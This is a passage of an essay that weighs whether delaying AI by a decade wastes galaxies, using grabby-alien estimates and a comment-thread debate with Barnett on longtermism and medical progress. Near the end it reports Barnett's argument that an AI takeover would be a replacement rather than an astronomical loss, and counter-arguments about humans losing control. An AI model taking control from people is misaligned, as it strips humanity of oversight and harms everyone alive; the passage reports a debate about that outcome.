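| Speed of both (share of light speed) | Share of its reach the younger one keeps | Part of that lost by starting ten years late | Galaxies lost | Galaxies lost with no rival |
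|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 1 in 220 million | 4 | 4 |
| 80% | 13% | 1 in 70 million | 17 | 16 |
| 99% | 0.6% | 1 in 3 million | 36 | 31 |

An older civilisation expanding at 99% of light speed follows close behind its own light. When the younger civilisation can first see it, the older one's frontier is only 30 million light years away, and the two will meet in about 15 million years. Ten years is a much larger fraction of 15 million years than of 16.5 billion. Olson finds that above about 75% of light speed, increasing both civilisations' speed leaves the younger one with less, because the older one's head start matters more.

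When there is a rival, the share of its territory that the younger civilisation loses by starting later is up to 180 times as large. The number of galaxies it loses hardly changes, because its territory is much smaller.

Astronomers have not seen any such civilisation, but the fastest-expanding ones would be hard to spot because their probes would arrive soon after their light. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) argue in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that such civilisations probably exist.

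Hanson and colleagues start from how early humans seem to have appeared. Suppose a planet must pass through *n* hard steps to produce a civilisation, each of which would usually take far longer than the planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them within a time *T* then grows as *T*ⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Most stars outlive the Sun, some by a factor of about 2,000, so nearly all civilisations ought to appear long after ours. Hanson and colleagues explain our early date by proposing a deadline. If expanding civilisations soon fill the universe, no civilisation can arise later in an empty region, so any that sees an empty sky must be early.

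They estimate the number of hard steps from the history of life on Earth, and the rate at which expanding civilisations appear by assuming that our date is typical. They infer the expansion speed from the empty sky, because we should see these civilisations' territories covering huge areas of it if they spread at much less than half of light speed. On these estimates, expanding civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe. If our descendants expand, they will meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, and each civilisation will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

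A rough calculation turns this into the cost of a decade. If both sides travel at the same speed and one starts ten years late, the point where they meet moves five years' travel closer to its home. If the meeting comes *M* years after the start, and there are neighbours in every direction, then

share lost ≈ 3 × 5 / *M*.

A decade's delay loses about one part in 13 million of a civilization's territory if the civilizations meet after 200 million years, and one part in 130 million if they meet after 2 billion. Competition of this kind therefore makes the share lost between 4 and 40 times as large as it would be in an empty universe. The number of galaxies lost is smaller, because civilizations that meet early have small territories. The delay loses between about a hundredth and a quarter of one galaxy, compared with 30 in an empty universe.

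The worst case is that aliens arrive before anyone has left. In one of Hanson and colleagues' scenarios, with six hard steps and expansion at half the speed of light, our descendants have a 1% chance of meeting aliens within 19 million years if they expand. If they stay home, aliens would take about twice as long to reach them. If the risk is spread evenly over that longer period, the chance that aliens arrive in any given decade is about one in 400 million.

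If somebody else settles a galaxy, its resources are still used, so it isn't wasted in Bostrom's sense. Losing it is bad for humanity, but from an impartial point of view it is bad only if the new owners do something less valuable with it than our descendants would have.

The model is also disputed. Tristan Cook rebuilt it but reported that he could not reproduce its finding that expanding aliens lie in our future. A reply on Hanson's blog, *Cook’s Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, describes Cook's main concern as how the estimates change with different ways of reasoning from one's own place in the universe. Philosophers have argued about such reasoning for decades, so the share lost to competition could well be zero.

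The economist Wim Naudé cites possible aliens as a precautionary reason to accelerate AI. He relies partly on the Dark Forest hypothesis, which holds that civilisations hide and destroy any others they notice. The chance that an enemy is already on its way at nearly the speed of light and will arrive next century is tiny, and nobody could do much about it, except perhaps with very advanced technology. If the worry is territory, a ten-year head start is worth at most about one part in 13 million of humanity's share, by the estimates above. Rushing would lose more than that if it raised the risk of an AI catastrophe by one in a million.

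### Costs that have nothing to do with the stars

Some people who want faster AI don't care whether cosmic expansion starts later. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) argues that forecasts about the next billion years deserve very little weight. Experts with plenty of data still disagree about what a housing policy will do over 20 or 30 years, and nobody would accept a catastrophic war now because of calculated benefits over the next billion years. He thinks people should judge AI by its predictable effects, which are mostly near-term.

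Barnett's objection is aimed at people who would delay AI to protect the far future, but it also applies to the claim that a delay wastes the stars. Anyone who ignores effects over billions of years has to ignore the lost galaxies too. But a discount must be extremely steep to make the loss small. Counting far-future lives at a thousandth of their full value still leaves the equivalent of 10¹⁹ of Bostrom's 10²² lives. To bring the loss below a billion lives, the weight would have to be less than one in ten trillion, which is closer to ignoring such effects than to discounting them.

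Some long-run forecasts are also much safer than others. Charlie Guthmann, replying to Barnett, says that someone who had never seen a rainforest couldn't guess which animals live there but could guess that they eat and drink. The retreat of the galaxies is one of the safer forecasts because it depends on physics, not politics. It is much harder to predict what people will do with the galaxies, or whether a pause in the 2030s would still affect when they set out.

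Barnett asks supporters of a pause to show that its benefits would not "wash out" over the very long run. People who say that a pause wastes the stars owe the same kind of evidence. A later start has permanent effects, because a galaxy that has gone out of reach never comes back. But delaying AI may not delay the launch if something else holds up the probes.

His other main objection is that if AI is delayed by a decade, nearly a billion people whom faster medical progress might have saved will die of disease and old age. That number looks high, since about 60 million people die each year from all causes, but even a fraction of it would be a terrible loss. This loss doesn't depend on when the probes leave, because a pause could delay every cure by ten years without affecting the first launch.

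Guthmann doubts that AI would speed up medical progress as much as Barnett hopes. He says drugs take at least seven years to win approval, and drugs related to the new weight-loss treatments were in development for half a century. If sufficiently capable AI arrived in 2030, he wouldn't expect it to have a large effect on the drugs people take until the early 2040s. This lowers the number of lives at stake in the first decade. But a pause could still delay new drugs just as much, because if trials can't begin until AI has found a drug, patients would get it ten years later if AI found it ten years later.

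Another commenter, Guy Raveh, suggests speeding up biological tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing down language models. Barnett replies that medical progress depends on the wider economy. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they depended on developments in other industries, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. He thinks general-purpose AI agents would do far more for health than specialised tools, and that they are dangerous for the same reason they are useful. If he is right, a pause on general-purpose systems would delay medical progress even if it exempted medical AI.

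Barnett also argues that an AI takeover would not be an astronomical loss, because the AIs would build a civilisation of their own and could settle the stars. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement and counts it mainly as a disaster for the eight billion people alive. This argument reduces the benefit that is supposed to outweigh the loss from delay, not the loss itself, because a pause that prevents a takeover would save far less.

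David Denkenberger answers that this works only if a universe run by AIs would be worth almost exactly as much as one run by people, because even a slight difference, multiplied across the galaxies, would matter more than everyone alive today. Barnett says that preventing a takeover now may only postpone the loss of human control, so the difference would last a short time rather than billions of years. Denkenberger also thinks humans will probably lose control eventually, but replies that even a small chance of keeping it would leave the stakes astronomical. Toby Tremlett adds that someone could use AI to make a biological weapon. If it caused human extinction before machines could keep the power stations running themselves, neither people nor machines would be left to start the expansion.

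Barnett wants to weigh lives saved against lives lost. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. For people now alive, one percentage point of extinction risk equals about 80 million expected deaths, far fewer than he expects from ten years of slower medical progress. For someone who measures the loss in stars and thinks extinction would leave them empty, the one-point cut in risk outweighs the loss from a ten-year delay by a factor of more than five million.
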